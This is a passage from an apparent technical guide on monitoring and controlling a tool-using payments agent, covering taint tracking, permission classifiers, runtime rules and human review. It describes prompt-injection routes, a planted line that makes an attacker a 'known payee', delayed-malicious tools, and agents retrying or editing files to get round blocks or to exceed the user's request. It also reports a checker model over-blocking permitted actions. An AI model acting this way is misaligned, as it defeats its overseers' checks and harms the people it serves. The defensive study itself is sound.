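A team can reduce over-tainting by dividing the work among several agents, so that a label in one agent's conversation doesn't reach the others. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated this in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, using thousands of random tasks made up of interdependent tool calls. They counted the calls that introduced a sensitive label or ran under one.

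The share fell when there were more agents, when only a few of them had the sensitive tools, and when agents could pass data to each other directly. A central coordinator raised the share, because everything it forwarded left a label behind. In a task of twenty calls, four of them sensitive, the increase over direct links was about five percentage points.

Direct links also add monitoring work. Five fully connected agents have 10 links, and twenty have 190. Even with ideal connections, labels spread to many calls, so Gregory and colleagues conclude that design alone isn't enough and that systems need a safe way to remove labels. Their simulation contained no language models, and the size of the effect in real agents is unknown.

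Another approach is to estimate which inputs a model used and drop the labels of the others. *Sightline* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this by measuring attention, the mechanism through which a language model draws on earlier text as it writes. It runs the recorded prompt and answer once through an open model and measures how strongly the answer drew on each input. A classifier trained on labelled examples separates the inputs a model used from those it only read. Xu and colleagues set the classifier's threshold so that it misses about 1% of the used inputs.

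On model calls from 2,103 groups of open-source projects, Sightline dropped between 44% and 66% of the unnecessary labels, depending on the model. Only 12% to 14% of the inputs had no effect on the answer, so this amounted to roughly 5% to 9% of all labels. For a single model call, the assumption that every input affects the answer is usually right.

The results on AgentDojo are more encouraging. With a looser threshold, Sightline removed half of the unnecessary labels from an agent's tool calls and missed 3.9% of the real flows. A policy that used the remaining labels still blocked all 34 calls that carried out an attack, though that is too few to rule out a failure rate of several percent. Sightline took 0.12 to 0.20 seconds per recorded call. When it ran while the model was writing, it added about 2% to the time.

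The 1% miss rate is an average over calls like those Xu and colleagues used to set the threshold. Attackers look for the calls that get missed, and a server that adds a tool may produce new kinds of calls. The team would have to recheck the threshold after such changes.

### Auditing the run afterwards

Cai, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Ghost in the Agent*, present NeuroTaint, which reads the agent's log after the run and works out which untrusted sources influenced which sinks. It can therefore look for three kinds of flow that are hard to follow during a run:

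- **Reworded content.** NeuroTaint looks for exact copies, shared fragments and passages with a similar meaning, so it can connect a paraphrase to its source.
- **Influence on a decision.** If no content matches, it asks a language model whether the agent would still have made the call if the source had contained something neutral.
- **Content stored for later.** It saves labels along with anything the agent puts in its memory, and restores them when a later session retrieves it.

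Cai and colleagues tested NeuroTaint on 400 scenarios of their own, half of which contained a real flow from an untrusted source to a sink. NeuroTaint found 187 of the 200 flows and raised 16 false alarms, for a recall of 93.5% and a precision of 92.1%. Most of its misses were flows that the agent had reworded several times or stored between sessions.

FIDES found 108 flows in the same test and raised 106 false alarms. The comparison is hardly fair, because Costa and colleagues designed FIDES to block unsafe calls, while Cai and colleagues used it to report a flow whenever a known path leads from a source to a sink. On InjecAgent, an existing benchmark labelled by whether the agent's action was unsafe, the two systems did almost equally well.

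The audit took an average of 0.25 seconds per unit of execution, and each question about a decision used 457 tokens. The audit doesn't delay the agent, but it can't stop a payment either. It also depends on an accurate log, and Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Agent Traces to Trust*, found few systems with any reported protection against tampering.

NeuroTaint reports data flows whether or not they are harmful. Invoice data is supposed to influence payments, so NeuroTaint would correctly report a flow for nearly every payment the finance team makes. The team would get more from auditing flows that should never happen, such as suppliers' bank details reaching the chat tool.

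A second review can remove false alarms, but it can also lower recall. When Claude Opus 4.6 reviewed the 203 flows that NeuroTaint had reported, it dismissed all 16 false ones but also some real ones, which reduced recall from 93.5% to 89.5%.

### Applying this to the payments agent

The slowdowns measured on phones and servers are a poor guide to the overhead of tracking data in an agent. Combining two labels takes a tiny fraction of a second, while a single model call often takes several seconds. The main drawbacks for an agent are extra model calls and tasks that it can no longer complete. The methods that made older trackers practical are still useful because they also reduce these drawbacks.

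TaintDroid showed that coarse labels can be good enough if they follow natural boundaries. For the payments agent, the natural boundary is a field in a tool's result, so each field can have one label. For example, the time the company's own server received an email can be trusted, while the body is untrusted. One label for the whole mailbox would be simpler, but the agent then couldn't use the time without making its conversation untrusted.

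SandTrap's approach suggests adding work only where untrusted data appears. For example, the quarantined model would run only when the agent opens an invoice. When the agent is posting yesterday's totals from the company's own ledger, it has no untrusted data to hide, so the extra model call would be wasted.

**The design review can make some checks unnecessary.** If the workflow graph shows that nothing from the mailbox can reach the tool that posts those totals, that tool doesn't need a label check as long as the graph and the tools stay the same. The hashes from the approval can serve as Iodine's quick test. When one no longer matches, the software goes back to checking every call, and the agent can continue with the tools that haven't changed. The team should keep labelling the mailbox even while no check uses the labels, because otherwise notes stored in the meantime would have no labels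 when the checks return.

The comparison with Iodine fails on error detection. Iodine can detect a wrong assumption immediately because a simple test shows whether the override is on, but no such test shows that a model used an input Sightline classified as unused. A wrong guess about a model lets untrusted data through unlabeled and unnoticed, rather than slowing the program as it would in Iodine.

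The finance team should therefore choose an approach for each tool based on what is at stake. For the payment scheduler, it should assume that every input influenced the call and accept that some harmless payments will wait for a person to review them. For the chat tool, where mistakes are embarrassing but rarely expensive, it can estimate which inputs influenced the call and let more calls through.

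## Setting the alarm threshold and the reviewers' workload

Every payment held for review takes up a reviewer's time, so the finance team has to decide how suspicious a call must look before a check stops it. This level is the alarm threshold. A lower threshold catches more harmful calls but also stops more harmless ones.

### Forty false alarms for four true ones

Suppose an agent makes 10,000 tool calls, 5 of them harmful, and a check screens every call with a false-positive rate of 0.4% and a miss rate of 17%. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives these rates for the classifier that approves actions in its coding agent. The check would flag about 40 harmless calls (9,995 × 0.004) and about 4 harmful ones (5 × 0.83), so about one alarm in eleven would be correct.

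Catching more harmful calls would barely change that ratio. Halving the miss rate would add less than half a correct alarm, while halving the false-positive rate would remove 20 false alarms.

The payments agent makes about 1,800 calls a day, so this check would raise about seven false alarms a day, or 150 a month. If a criminal sends one forged invoice a month, the team will examine about 150 harmless calls for each one, and the check will still miss about one forged invoice in six.

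### Rates per call and rates per run

People tend to notice whether their task was interrupted, not what share of calls went through. If each call independently has a 0.4% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in a session of 100 calls is 1 − 0.996^100, or about 33%.

In practice, false alarms probably cluster, because an agent that does something unusual once often does it again. The average would still be 0.4 per session, but fewer sessions would have any. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at Gusto, a payroll software company, had at least one block, correct or mistaken. If false alarms were independent and occurred on 0.4% of calls, about 10% of sessions only 26 calls long would have at least one.

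The same check has a much higher false-positive rate when it is measured per run instead of per call. The payments agent needs six calls for each invoice, so a false-positive rate of 0.4% per call becomes 2.4% per invoice. Conversely, a check that flags 29.3% of harmless six-call runs would flag about 6% of harmless calls. Comparing two checks therefore requires knowing whether each rate is per call or per run.

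### Five rules that require an approval

The 29.3% comes from Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*. They wrote five general rules in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order of events, and replayed recorded agent runs against them. Each rule requires an earlier approval for one kind of risky action: destroying something, switching off a protection, committing money, sending data outside, or changing a setting or device. The first rule is

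□ ∀a (destructive(a) → ◆ approved(a))

This means that at every point in the run (□), every action a (∀a) that is destructive must have been approved earlier (◆).

The main test used AgentDojo runs by GPT-4o, an older model, with no defences. The rules flagged 1,354 of 1,931 successful attacks and 36 of 123 harmless runs:

| Type of task | Successful attacks flagged | Harmless runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
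| Banking | 97.4% | 79.2% |
| Slack | 63.9% | 15.4% |
| Office | 62.9% | 21.7% |
| Travel | 16.5% | 11.1% |
| All | 70.1% | 29.3% |

In 52.4% of the successful attacks, a rule raised an alarm before the final harmful call, and in another 17.7% it did so at that call. An enforcement layer could in principle have acted in time in both groups.

The false alarms occur because AgentDojo users have no chance to approve actions. An approval is a reply to a proposed action, but the user gives one instruction at the start and the agent then works alone. None of the 6,899 recorded runs contains an approval, so a rule against payments without approval flags every payment. Most harmless banking tasks include an action that the rules require approval for, so the rules flag most of those tasks.

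Kekatos and colleagues looked for approvals in another benchmark, τ-bench, whose agents must get the user's confirmation before changing anything. In 52.5% of its 1,980 recorded runs, the user gave permission before a change. The same rules would probably raise fewer false alarms there, but τ-bench contains no attacks, so it can't show how many the rules would catch.

The finance team could cause the same problem by approving payments over the phone. The enforcement layer would have no record of the approval and would flag the payment anyway. Each approval should therefore go into the layer's log, with the exact payee and amount.

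### Known payees, and how an attacker becomes one

A genuine supplier's account number usually appears in past transactions, whereas an attacker's may appear only in the text of an email. Kekatos and colleagues therefore wrote a narrower rule that flags a transfer only if the payee has not appeared in a sender or recipient field earlier in the run.

| Rule for banking tasks | Successful attacks flagged | Harmless runs flagged |
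|---|---|---|
| Any payment without an approval | 79.2% | 44.0% |
| Any payment to an unknown payee | 70.0% | 24.0% |

These figures are for single rules, while the banking figures in the earlier table count an alarm from any of the five. There were only 25 harmless runs here, so 24% is six runs. The narrower rule also removed 75 false alarms in a larger set of 700 harmless banking runs by various models.

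The narrower rule's weakness is that an attacker may have written some of the text it relies on. The researchers added one line to each flagged run, naming the attacker's account in the format of a transaction record. The rule then accepted the attacker as a known payee in 94% of the 403 flagged banking runs. A similar rule for email recipients failed in 99% of 203 runs.

The fix is to accept a payee only from the response to a lookup the agent made. A planted line doesn't answer any lookup, so the rule no longer accepts a payee from it. With this change, none of the planted lines worked, and the rule flagged the same number of attacks and harmless runs as before. An attacker who controls the lookup tool could still get past the rule.

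The weak and repaired rules give identical results when there is no attacker, so a team that tested only on ordinary invoices would never notice the difference. For the payments agent, the layer should keep its own copy of each response from the supplier lookup and compare account numbers with that copy.

Even the narrower rule would take clerks six hours a day if it flagged 24% of 300 daily invoices and each flagged invoice took five minutes to review. The five general rules, at a flag rate of 79.2%, would take almost 20 hours. Kekatos and colleagues consider the general rules suitable for choosing which runs a person should review, but not for blocking.

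### When the data changes before the payment

If a clerk approves a €14,000 payment at 10:00 and the agent makes it at 10:20, somebody may have edited the supplier's record in between. A commit guard checks, at the moment an action takes effect, whether the data behind it is out of date, and blocks the action if so. The difficulty is deciding which changes to the data should block an action.

In *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) compared three kinds of guard on 16 database operations, such as deleting a file or granting access. They changed the data just before the agent's write. Without a guard, 45.5% of writes were unsafe. The table shows how often each guard blocked a write after a harmless change, and gives an equivalent change for the payments agent.

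| The guard blocks if | Blocked after a harmless change | A harmless change that would trigger it |
|---|---|---|
| Anything in the system has changed | 100% | Another supplier moves offices |
| The record itself has changed | 80% | This supplier gets a new phone number |
| A condition for the action no longer holds | 0% | None |

The 80% figure depends on the mix of changes in the test. Every guard blocked all unsafe writes when the danger was among the conditions the researchers had listed.

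The tests also included five dangers that were not on the list. The third guard missed all five. The first two caught three, because those changed the record, but missed the two that happened in separate tables. In one of those two, another job had started using a file that the agent was about to delete. All three guards would likewise miss a payment freeze recorded only in the legal department's files.

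The finance team could use the third guard for routine payments and add the second for payments over €10,000. There would be few false blocks on these larger payments, and the second guard might catch a change that nobody had thought to list.

The second guard compares version numbers, so it needs the number of the version the agent read. That number should come from the software's own log. When Zheng and colleagues used the number the model had written in its call, 4.9% of decisions led to unsafe writes. Some models wrote a wrong number, which sometimes matched the record's new version.

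### Two filters in a row

Claude Code's auto mode replaces most approval prompts with a classifier, a language model that decides whether each action may run. Its first stage answers only yes or no and has instructions to block when in doubt. If that stage flags an action, a second stage examines the same information and reasons before deciding. Anthropic tested this design on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees, 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, and 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data.

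| | Harmless calls blocked | Real harmful actions missed | Artificial leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

In the example with 5 harmful calls in 10,000, the first stage alone would raise about 850 false alarms and catch 4.7 harmful calls on average. Both stages together would raise 40 false alarms and catch 4.2 harmful calls. Adding the second stage removes about 810 false alarms but misses another 0.5 harmful calls on average. That is a good tradeoff if every alarm interrupts somebody, but less so if the missed call deletes a production database.

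With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. The cases are also limited to actions that an employee refused or somebody flagged later, so they leave out harmful actions that nobody noticed.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. For example, a user asks the agent to clean up a proposed code change, and the classifier treats this as permission to overwrite the code's shared history. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tools' results. This makes it harder for the agent or a planted instruction to manipulate the classifier into approving an action, but it also prevents the classifier from checking whether a job number came from a real query or the agent made it up.

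### Why another test found an 81% miss rate

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode in April on 128 requests, many of them deliberately vague. A typical request asks the agent to cancel old computing jobs when similar jobs belong to other people. The agent attempted 253 actions that changed something, and 142 of them were unsafe. Auto mode let through 115 of the unsafe actions, or 81%.

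Part of the explanation is that 93 of the actions never reached the classifier. Auto mode allows file edits inside the project folder without a check, because users can usually review them through version control. But when the normal command for deleting stored objects was missing, the agent edited the file that listed them instead, which had the same effect. Of these unchecked edits, 51 were unsafe. Among the 160 actions it judged, the classifier missed 70.3% of the unsafe ones and blocked 31.9% of the safe ones.

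The 17% and 81% rates can both be correct because they come from different work. Anthropic's cases came from its employees' ordinary sessions, while the stress test put permitted and forbidden targets side by side. Ji and colleagues themselves say the two rates are not comparable. A finance team shouldn't expect either rate for its own agent.

A later study, *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), explains much of what went wrong in the stress test. It ran the same 128 tasks on newer versions of Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code, whose checkers missed 54%, 93% and 80% of the forbidden actions, respectively. However, 132 of the 143 forbidden actions broke a rule that appeared in neither the user's request nor the tools' results, such as a rule that users may delete only their own files.

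The researchers then added a sentence to each request stating what the agent was allowed to change, and had the checkers judge the same actions again:

| | Missed, original request | Missed, scope stated | False blocks, original request | False blocks, scope stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

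(The rates for the original requests differ slightly from the first run because the checkers don't always give the same verdict twice.)

Moving a threshold normally reduces one kind of error and increases the other, but stating the scope reduced both. It also helped the agents, which attempted no forbidden actions in 384 runs when they started the tasks again with the scope in the request. Real instructions will probably work less well, because Yang and colleagues took their scope sentences from the benchmark's answer key. For the payments agent, "pay this week's invoices" could become "pay invoices that arrived since Monday, match a purchase order and belong to the Dublin office".

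A stronger model was not a reliable substitute. With Claude Opus 5.5 as the checker, Claude Code missed 1 of 24 forbidden actions instead of 10, but it wrongly blocked 134 of 224 permitted actions instead of 23. The model had refused to answer in the second stage, and Claude Code treats a missing answer as a block. The miss rate alone would have made the change look like a large improvement.

### People who approve almost everything

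The obvious alternative is to ask a person. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes, which suggests that they pay more attention to plans. The high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, because most prompts are harmless.

Anthropic had a research company hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the software replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

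Adding a tester after the classifier would have helped very little. The testers rejected only 6 of the 116 commands the classifier missed, so the two together would have caught 89.6%.

Anthropic makes auto mode and commissioned the comparison, so an independent repeat would be valuable. The testers may have been less careful than usual because they worked in a practice environment where a mistake couldn't harm their own projects. Anthropic also gives no false-positive rate for this test, and a check that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Still, these objections can't easily explain a gap of 75 percentage points.

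Evidence from real sessions is consistent with this but weaker. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. People often chose the mode themselves, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents and found that 64% often approved at least one type of action without close review. The share was still 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, so a developer who reviews code carefully can still approve an action such as deleting files without close review.

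Knowing about the risks did not seem to make developers more careful. Of those who had heard of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved actions without close review, compared with 43% of the others. People who use agents more may both hear of more incidents and approve more actions, although the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. The answers are self-reported, and the sample doesn't represent all developers. The researchers discarded 380 of 583 responses, mostly because people had completed the survey too quickly.

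By November 2026, auto mode had become the default mode for interactive sessions on every Claude Code plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

### Giving the reviewer something to check

The prompts themselves cause some of the inattention. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those cases the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative (some cases involved both). For instance, a prompt to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code that file contains to run.

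*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents Caper, an approver that judges a command by its effects instead of its text. Caper runs each command in an isolated copy of the workspace and lists what changed, which sensitive files the command read, and what it tried to send. A language model then compares the list with the user's task. If the model approves, Caper keeps the result. Otherwise, it restores the earlier state and gives the agent the reason.

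Caper was tested on 102 tasks in which an ordinary command called a tool with hidden harmful code. Each task had a harmless twin with the same request and command, so an approver that reads only those can't tell the two apart. Harm occurred in 7.8% of the dangerous tasks with Caper and in at least 35.3% with each of six existing systems. Caper blocked only 1.0% of the harmless twins.

The payments agent can't try out a payment and then undo it, but its prompts can still show a payment's consequences. Instead of the raw tool call, the clerk could see the account number on the invoice beside the one on file, along with the last three payments to that supplier. The survey offers some support for this, since developers who inspected line-by-line comparisons of code changes were less likely to approve four of the seven types of action, including destructive commands, without close review.

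### How likely must harm be before a check asks?

Asking a person about a flagged call is worthwhile if

p × r × L > c

where p is the chance that the call is harmful, r is the chance that the reviewer recognises the harm, L is the loss if it goes through, and c is the cost of the reviewer's time.

Suppose a forged invoice would cost the company €9,000 and a five-minute review costs €3. A perfect reviewer (r = 1) should look at any call with more than a 1 in 3,000 chance of being harmful. For a reviewer who catches only 13.6% of harmful calls, as the testers did, the chance must be at least about 1 in 400. The payments agent's alarms are worth reviewing even at that catch rate, since they include one forged invoice a month among about 150 false alarms.

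Asking about almost everything is less useful than it seems from the formula, because r falls as the number of questions rises. The team should first decide how many questions one person can examine properly in a day, then set the threshold to produce about that many. If the payments agent's daily work raises questions about 12 payments over €10,000, three mismatched account numbers and seven false alarms from a classifier, the clerk gets 22 questions and needs a little under two hours to examine them.

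If there are still too many alarms, the team should rank calls by expected loss (p × L) rather than by suspicion alone. A €9,000 payment with a 1% chance of being fraudulent has an expected loss of €90, while a €50 payment with a 10% chance has an expected loss of only €5.

### Where to block, ask or log

A human reviewer is most useful when they can find out something the software can't. If the software can already determine that a call shouldn't run, it should block the call itself. If the team can easily reverse the action, a log entry is usually enough.

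| What the payments agent tries to do | Response | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Call a tool that nobody has approved | Block | A hurried clerk shouldn't replace the tool review |
| Send a stored password outside the company | Block, with no override | The task never requires it |
| Pay an invoice that the company has already paid | Block and give the reason | The agent can mark it as a duplicate |
| Pay after the supplier's record has changed | Block and let the agent retry | The agent can read the new record |
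| Pay an account that differs from the one on file | Ask | A clerk can phone the supplier on a known number |
| Pay more than €10,000 | Ask | A manager may know whether the company ordered the goods |
| Post a note in the team's chat | Log | The team can delete it |
| Look up a supplier | Log | Nothing changes |

Claude Code also has blocks that users can't override in auto mode. Its classifier should never approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination, even if the user asks. To send them, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

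A log helps only if somebody reads it. In the survey by Wu, Wermke and colleagues, only 20% of developers said they logged or audited their agents' actions. The finance team could have a clerk read a random sample of 20 entries every Friday.

### Cheap retries and their limits

A false block does little harm if the agent can carry on. When auto mode blocks an action, it gives the agent the reason, and Anthropic reports that a false block leads to one retry, in which the agent usually finds another path. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the software stops and asks the user. A team can set a lower threshold for blocks that the agent can work around than for alarms that interrupt a person.

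In the commit-guard study, Zheng and colleagues tested how the reason given for a correct block affected what agents built on small open models did next. When the notice reported only that the version had changed and included a possibly outdated copy of the data, the agents retried the unsafe action 48.2% of the time. When it identified the failed condition and gave the current value, they retried 1.6% of the time. The guard still checked every retry, so the better notice mainly prevented useless attempts.

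Retrying doesn't help when there is no other acceptable way to do the task. If a check wrongly blocks a payment, the agent can't pay a safer supplier instead. Such a payment should go to a person after the first block.

Retries also give a harmful action more chances to get through. If a check misses 17% of harmful calls and the agent tries three different versions of the same one, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.83³, or 43%, assuming the verdicts are independent. The layer should therefore count blocks per invoice as well as per session, and hold an invoice for human review after its second block.

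## Dividing effort between review and monitoring, and testing the result

The finance team doesn't have enough time to run every available check. A skilled person has to review each tool change, and a clerk has to look into each monitoring alarm. The team needs both review and monitoring because each detects some failures that the other can't.

### Which check can find which failure

| Failure | Review before deployment | Monitoring during a run | What the check needs to know |
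|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty wiring, such as a loop with no exit | Finds it if developers fixed the workflow in advance | Finds it only when an input enters the faulty branch | The actual graph, and which steps need approval |
| Excess permission | Finds it before anyone uses it | Finds it only if the agent uses it by a monitored route | The access each step needs |
| Malicious package | May find it by reading the package or running it in a sandbox | May find it when the package touches files or the network | What the package is supposed to do |
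| Changed tool | Misses it until somebody reviews the tool again | Finds a changed definition before the next call, but may miss changed behaviour | The approved version and its hashes |
| Prompt injection | Finds the route from an untrusted source to a sink, but not the message | Can stop the resulting call | Where the data came from, and a trusted record to compare it with |
| Overeager action (the agent exceeds the user's request without any attack) | Can only limit which tools the agent has | Can stop the call | What the user authorised |
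| Harm built from harmless steps | Finds risky combinations in a fixed workflow | Can stop the last step if it keeps a history | Earlier calls, and totals across sessions |

The last column takes most of the work. For example, if nobody connects the legal department's list of frozen suppliers, neither a review nor a monitor will stop a payment to one of those suppliers.

Monitoring can't make up for some gaps in the review. If a configuration file exposes a password, an outsider can use that password without going through the agent. Zhang and colleagues describe exposed credentials as a risk that runtime request filters cannot address.

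Monitoring is better suited than review to catching harm built from harmless steps when the model picks its own tools. *Agent Smith in Action* (2026) describes a scanner that maps how 90,200 tools on 10,121 servers could feed data to one another. A reviewer can use such a map to see which links are possible, but can't tell which ones will be used, because the model or the user chooses them at run time.

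A tool can also be malicious from the start, with its harmful behaviour delayed. *MCP-DPT* (Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a tool that passes approval and turns harmful later, at a certain time or in a certain state. If the approved code already contained the delayed behaviour, the hash still matches, so only a careful reading of the code or a monitor that records the tool's effects could find it.

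Rostamzadeh and colleagues also assessed whether each of 13 defences is in a position to address each of 49 kinds of attack. They did not measure how many attacks each defence catches. Ten of the 13 address none of the attacks on the network connection between agent and server, so a team that uses two of those ten still has no protection there.

### A scanner, a rule engine and trained detectors on the same sessions

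King, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security*, compared review and monitoring checks on the same recorded sessions. They tampered with 31 real MCP servers and had an agent use them in isolated containers. For each session they recorded the server's tool list, the agent's transcript and the system calls. The main comparison uses 1,871 of the 4,047 sessions, including 731 in which an attack took effect.

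| Check | What it examined | Attack sessions flagged | Other sessions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco's MCP scanner | Tool list | 15.9% | 16.3% |
| XGBoost, a trained classifier | Tool list, transcript and system calls | 92.2% | 3.8% |
| TabPFN, a model pretrained on tables of data | Tool list, transcript and system calls | 91.7% | 4.0% |
| Qwen3-80B, a language model given 14 examples | Tool list, transcript and system calls | 73.2% | 7.3% |
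| Llama-3.1-8B, a small language model trained for the task | System calls | 98.1% | 2.6% |
| Falco, a rule engine (scored on the full collection) | System calls | 100% | 100% |

Falco flagged every session, including the harmless ones, so it caught every attack. Its default rules are meant for servers, where starting a command shell or writing a hidden temporary file is suspicious. Claude Code, the agent program in these sessions, does both as part of its normal work. Ranking sessions by how many rules fired hardly helped, since a random attack ranked above a random harmless session only 57% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

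The scanner did no better than chance, but the comparison is somewhat unfair because it ran offline, using only pattern rules and not its language model. The "other sessions" also include some in which the agent never used the tampered tool, so a correct warning about that tool counted as a false alarm.

The scanner read only the tool list, and 52 of the 82 tampered versions left that list unchanged. A hash of the package files would have flagged all 52 as changed, and a person reading the code might have found the harmful part. The result is therefore strong evidence against relying on a scan of tool descriptions, but little evidence of how well a full review would work.

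The trained detectors' figures are probably optimistic, because King and colleagues trained and tested them on the same kinds of attack. When they left one family of attacks out of training at a time, the detectors in the table ranked a random attack above a random harmless session between 81% and 92% of the time. Llama scored highest, with access to the network addresses that each session contacted. When the researchers hid those addresses and the names of temporary files, then retrained the model, its score fell from 92% to 76%, so part of its success may have come from recognising addresses used in the staged attacks.

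All the detectors ran on finished sessions, so none would have stopped a payment. Their accuracy also depends on the agent program. TabPFN scored only 66% on sessions from a different agent, largely because 57% of those sessions used no temporary files and the detector relied on every session having some.

The choice of evidence mattered as much as the choice of detector. For attacks that leaked data through log files, detectors averaged 98% with system calls and 59% with the tool list and transcript. For misleading references planted in documents, they averaged 70% with system calls and 91% with the tool list and transcript. The finance team can record system calls only for tools on its own machines, so it would have only the tool list and transcript for most of its 20 servers.

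### What a second check adds

Of the 731 attacks, 49 (6.7%) evaded both the scanner and XGBoost. Multiplying their separate miss rates (84.1% and 7.8%) gives 6.6%, so their errors look nearly independent. That doesn't make the scanner worth adding, because it caught 8 of the 57 attacks that XGBoost missed and would have added at least 140 false alarms.

Checks that work in similar ways are more likely to miss the same actions. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) tested combinations of runtime checks on 560 actions that should have been blocked. A set of pattern rules missed 13.4% and a language model acting as judge missed 10.5%. Together they missed 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected if their misses were independent. Two language model judges that each missed 10.5% together missed 5.2%, well above the expected 1.1%. Using judges from different companies did not clearly help.

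A check's own accuracy was also a poor guide to how much it added to the others. Extra rules for cloud services cut the pattern rules' misses by a fifth, but a group of three judges had already caught all the additional actions they flagged. A crude list of 50 forbidden patterns missed 86% of the actions on its own, yet it caught two or three that such a group had let through. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) argues more generally that a method with different weaknesses can be worth more than a more reliable one that fails in the same cases as the others.

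Yang did not test attackers who adapt, and says the results do not establish that the rules and the judges fail independently. The two failed together more often on a collection from another research team. The pattern rules also missed 53% of the harmful actions in a field they were not written for, so a method chosen because it is different still has to suit the work.

Yang's tests only compared runtime checks with each other, but the same problem could easily arise between review and monitoring. If one language model reads a tool's description during the review and also judges the agent's calls, a persuasive lie in that description may fool it both times. Ordinary code that compares account numbers would be a better second check.

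### A model of the combined miss rate

Consider failures that both a review and a monitor could find. Suppose the review catches a share s of them, the reviewed configuration is still current with probability c, and monitoring catches a share r. An outdated review catches nothing in this model, so the review's effective share is s × c. If the two checks miss independently, the share of failures that gets past both is

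(1 − sc)(1 − r)

With the invented values s = 0.8 and r = 0.7, the combined miss rate is 0.2 × 0.3 = 6% when the review is current. If the review has only an even chance of being current, the rate triples to 0.6 × 0.3 = 18%.

The formula also shows which improvement is worth paying for:

| Improvement | Miss rate if c = 1 | Miss rate if c = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6% | 18% |
| The review catches 90% instead of 80% | 3% | 16.5% |
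| Monitoring catches 80% instead of 70% | 4% | 12% |
| The team brings the review up to date | Already current | 6% |

A more thorough review helps more than better monitoring when the configuration stays the same, but it achieves very little when the configuration soon changes. If a change is likely soon, the team should first make sure that changes reach a reviewer, and then improve the monitoring.

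Shared blind spots raise the true miss rate. Suppose 10 of every 100 failures depend on information unavailable to both checks, such as the payment freeze. If the review still catches 80 of the 100 and monitoring still catches 70, then the review misses 10 of the other 90 and monitoring misses 20. If these misses are independent, about two failures get past both (90 × 10/90 × 20/90). Adding the 10 that neither can catch gives a combined miss rate of about 12%, twice what the formula predicts. With c = 0.5, the rate is 21% instead of 18%. In the worst case, the check with more misses catches nothing that the other missed, and the two rates rise to 20% and 30%.

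The value of c depends on how the team records its approvals. In Bharti's registry study, about 88% of records were unchanged after 30 days. If each finding belongs to one tool and lapses only when that tool changes, c is about 0.88 and the formula gives 9%. If one approval covers all 20 servers and lapses when any of them changes, c is about 0.08 and the rate is 28%. (Both figures assume that registry records change as often as the tools do, which is uncertain.)

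A failure that arrives with an update, as in the counterfeit Postmark package, has c = 0 because nobody has reviewed the new version. Pinning avoids this by preventing the new version from running.

### Where to spend the next hour

The first step is to remove access. If the supplier lookup can't edit bank details, protecting them from it doesn't depend on how often monitoring detects attempts to edit them.

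**Review time depends on how often a tool changes, and monitoring time on how often the agent calls it.** If the agent calls the supplier lookup 300 times a day and a monitor wrongly flags 0.4% of those calls, the false alarms take about two hours a month at five minutes each. Two one-hour reviews a month take equally long, but a review every working day would take about 21 hours. For a tool that changes daily, the team therefore has time for only a quick look at most changes.

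**Spend more where the team can't undo the action.** Together with the rate of change, this gives four cases:

| | The team can undo the action | The team can't undo the action |
|---|---|---|
| The tool rarely changes | Review it once, pin it and read a sample of the log | Review it fully, pin it and check every call before it runs |
| The tool often changes | Look quickly at each change, limit its access and log every call | Keep the agent from calling it directly |

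The chat tool belongs in the top left and the payment scheduler in the top right. The bottom right is the dangerous case, because reviews soon go out of date and mistakes are permanent. A mail package that updates weekly would belong there. The team could instead write a small mail tool that sends only to addresses on file, and give the agent that.

**The cost of a false block includes losses from the delay.** Holding a harmless payment takes about €3 of a clerk's time. If the delay also loses a 2% discount on a €9,000 invoice, the false block costs €183. Asking a perfect reviewer is then worthwhile only if the chance of fraud is above about 1 in 49, instead of 1 in 3,000. Payments with a discount therefore need exact rules, such as holding a payment when the account doesn't match the one on file, or a clerk who answers within the hour. A broad suspicion score is better suited to actions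 that the agent can retry or postpone at no cost.

### From findings to rules and back

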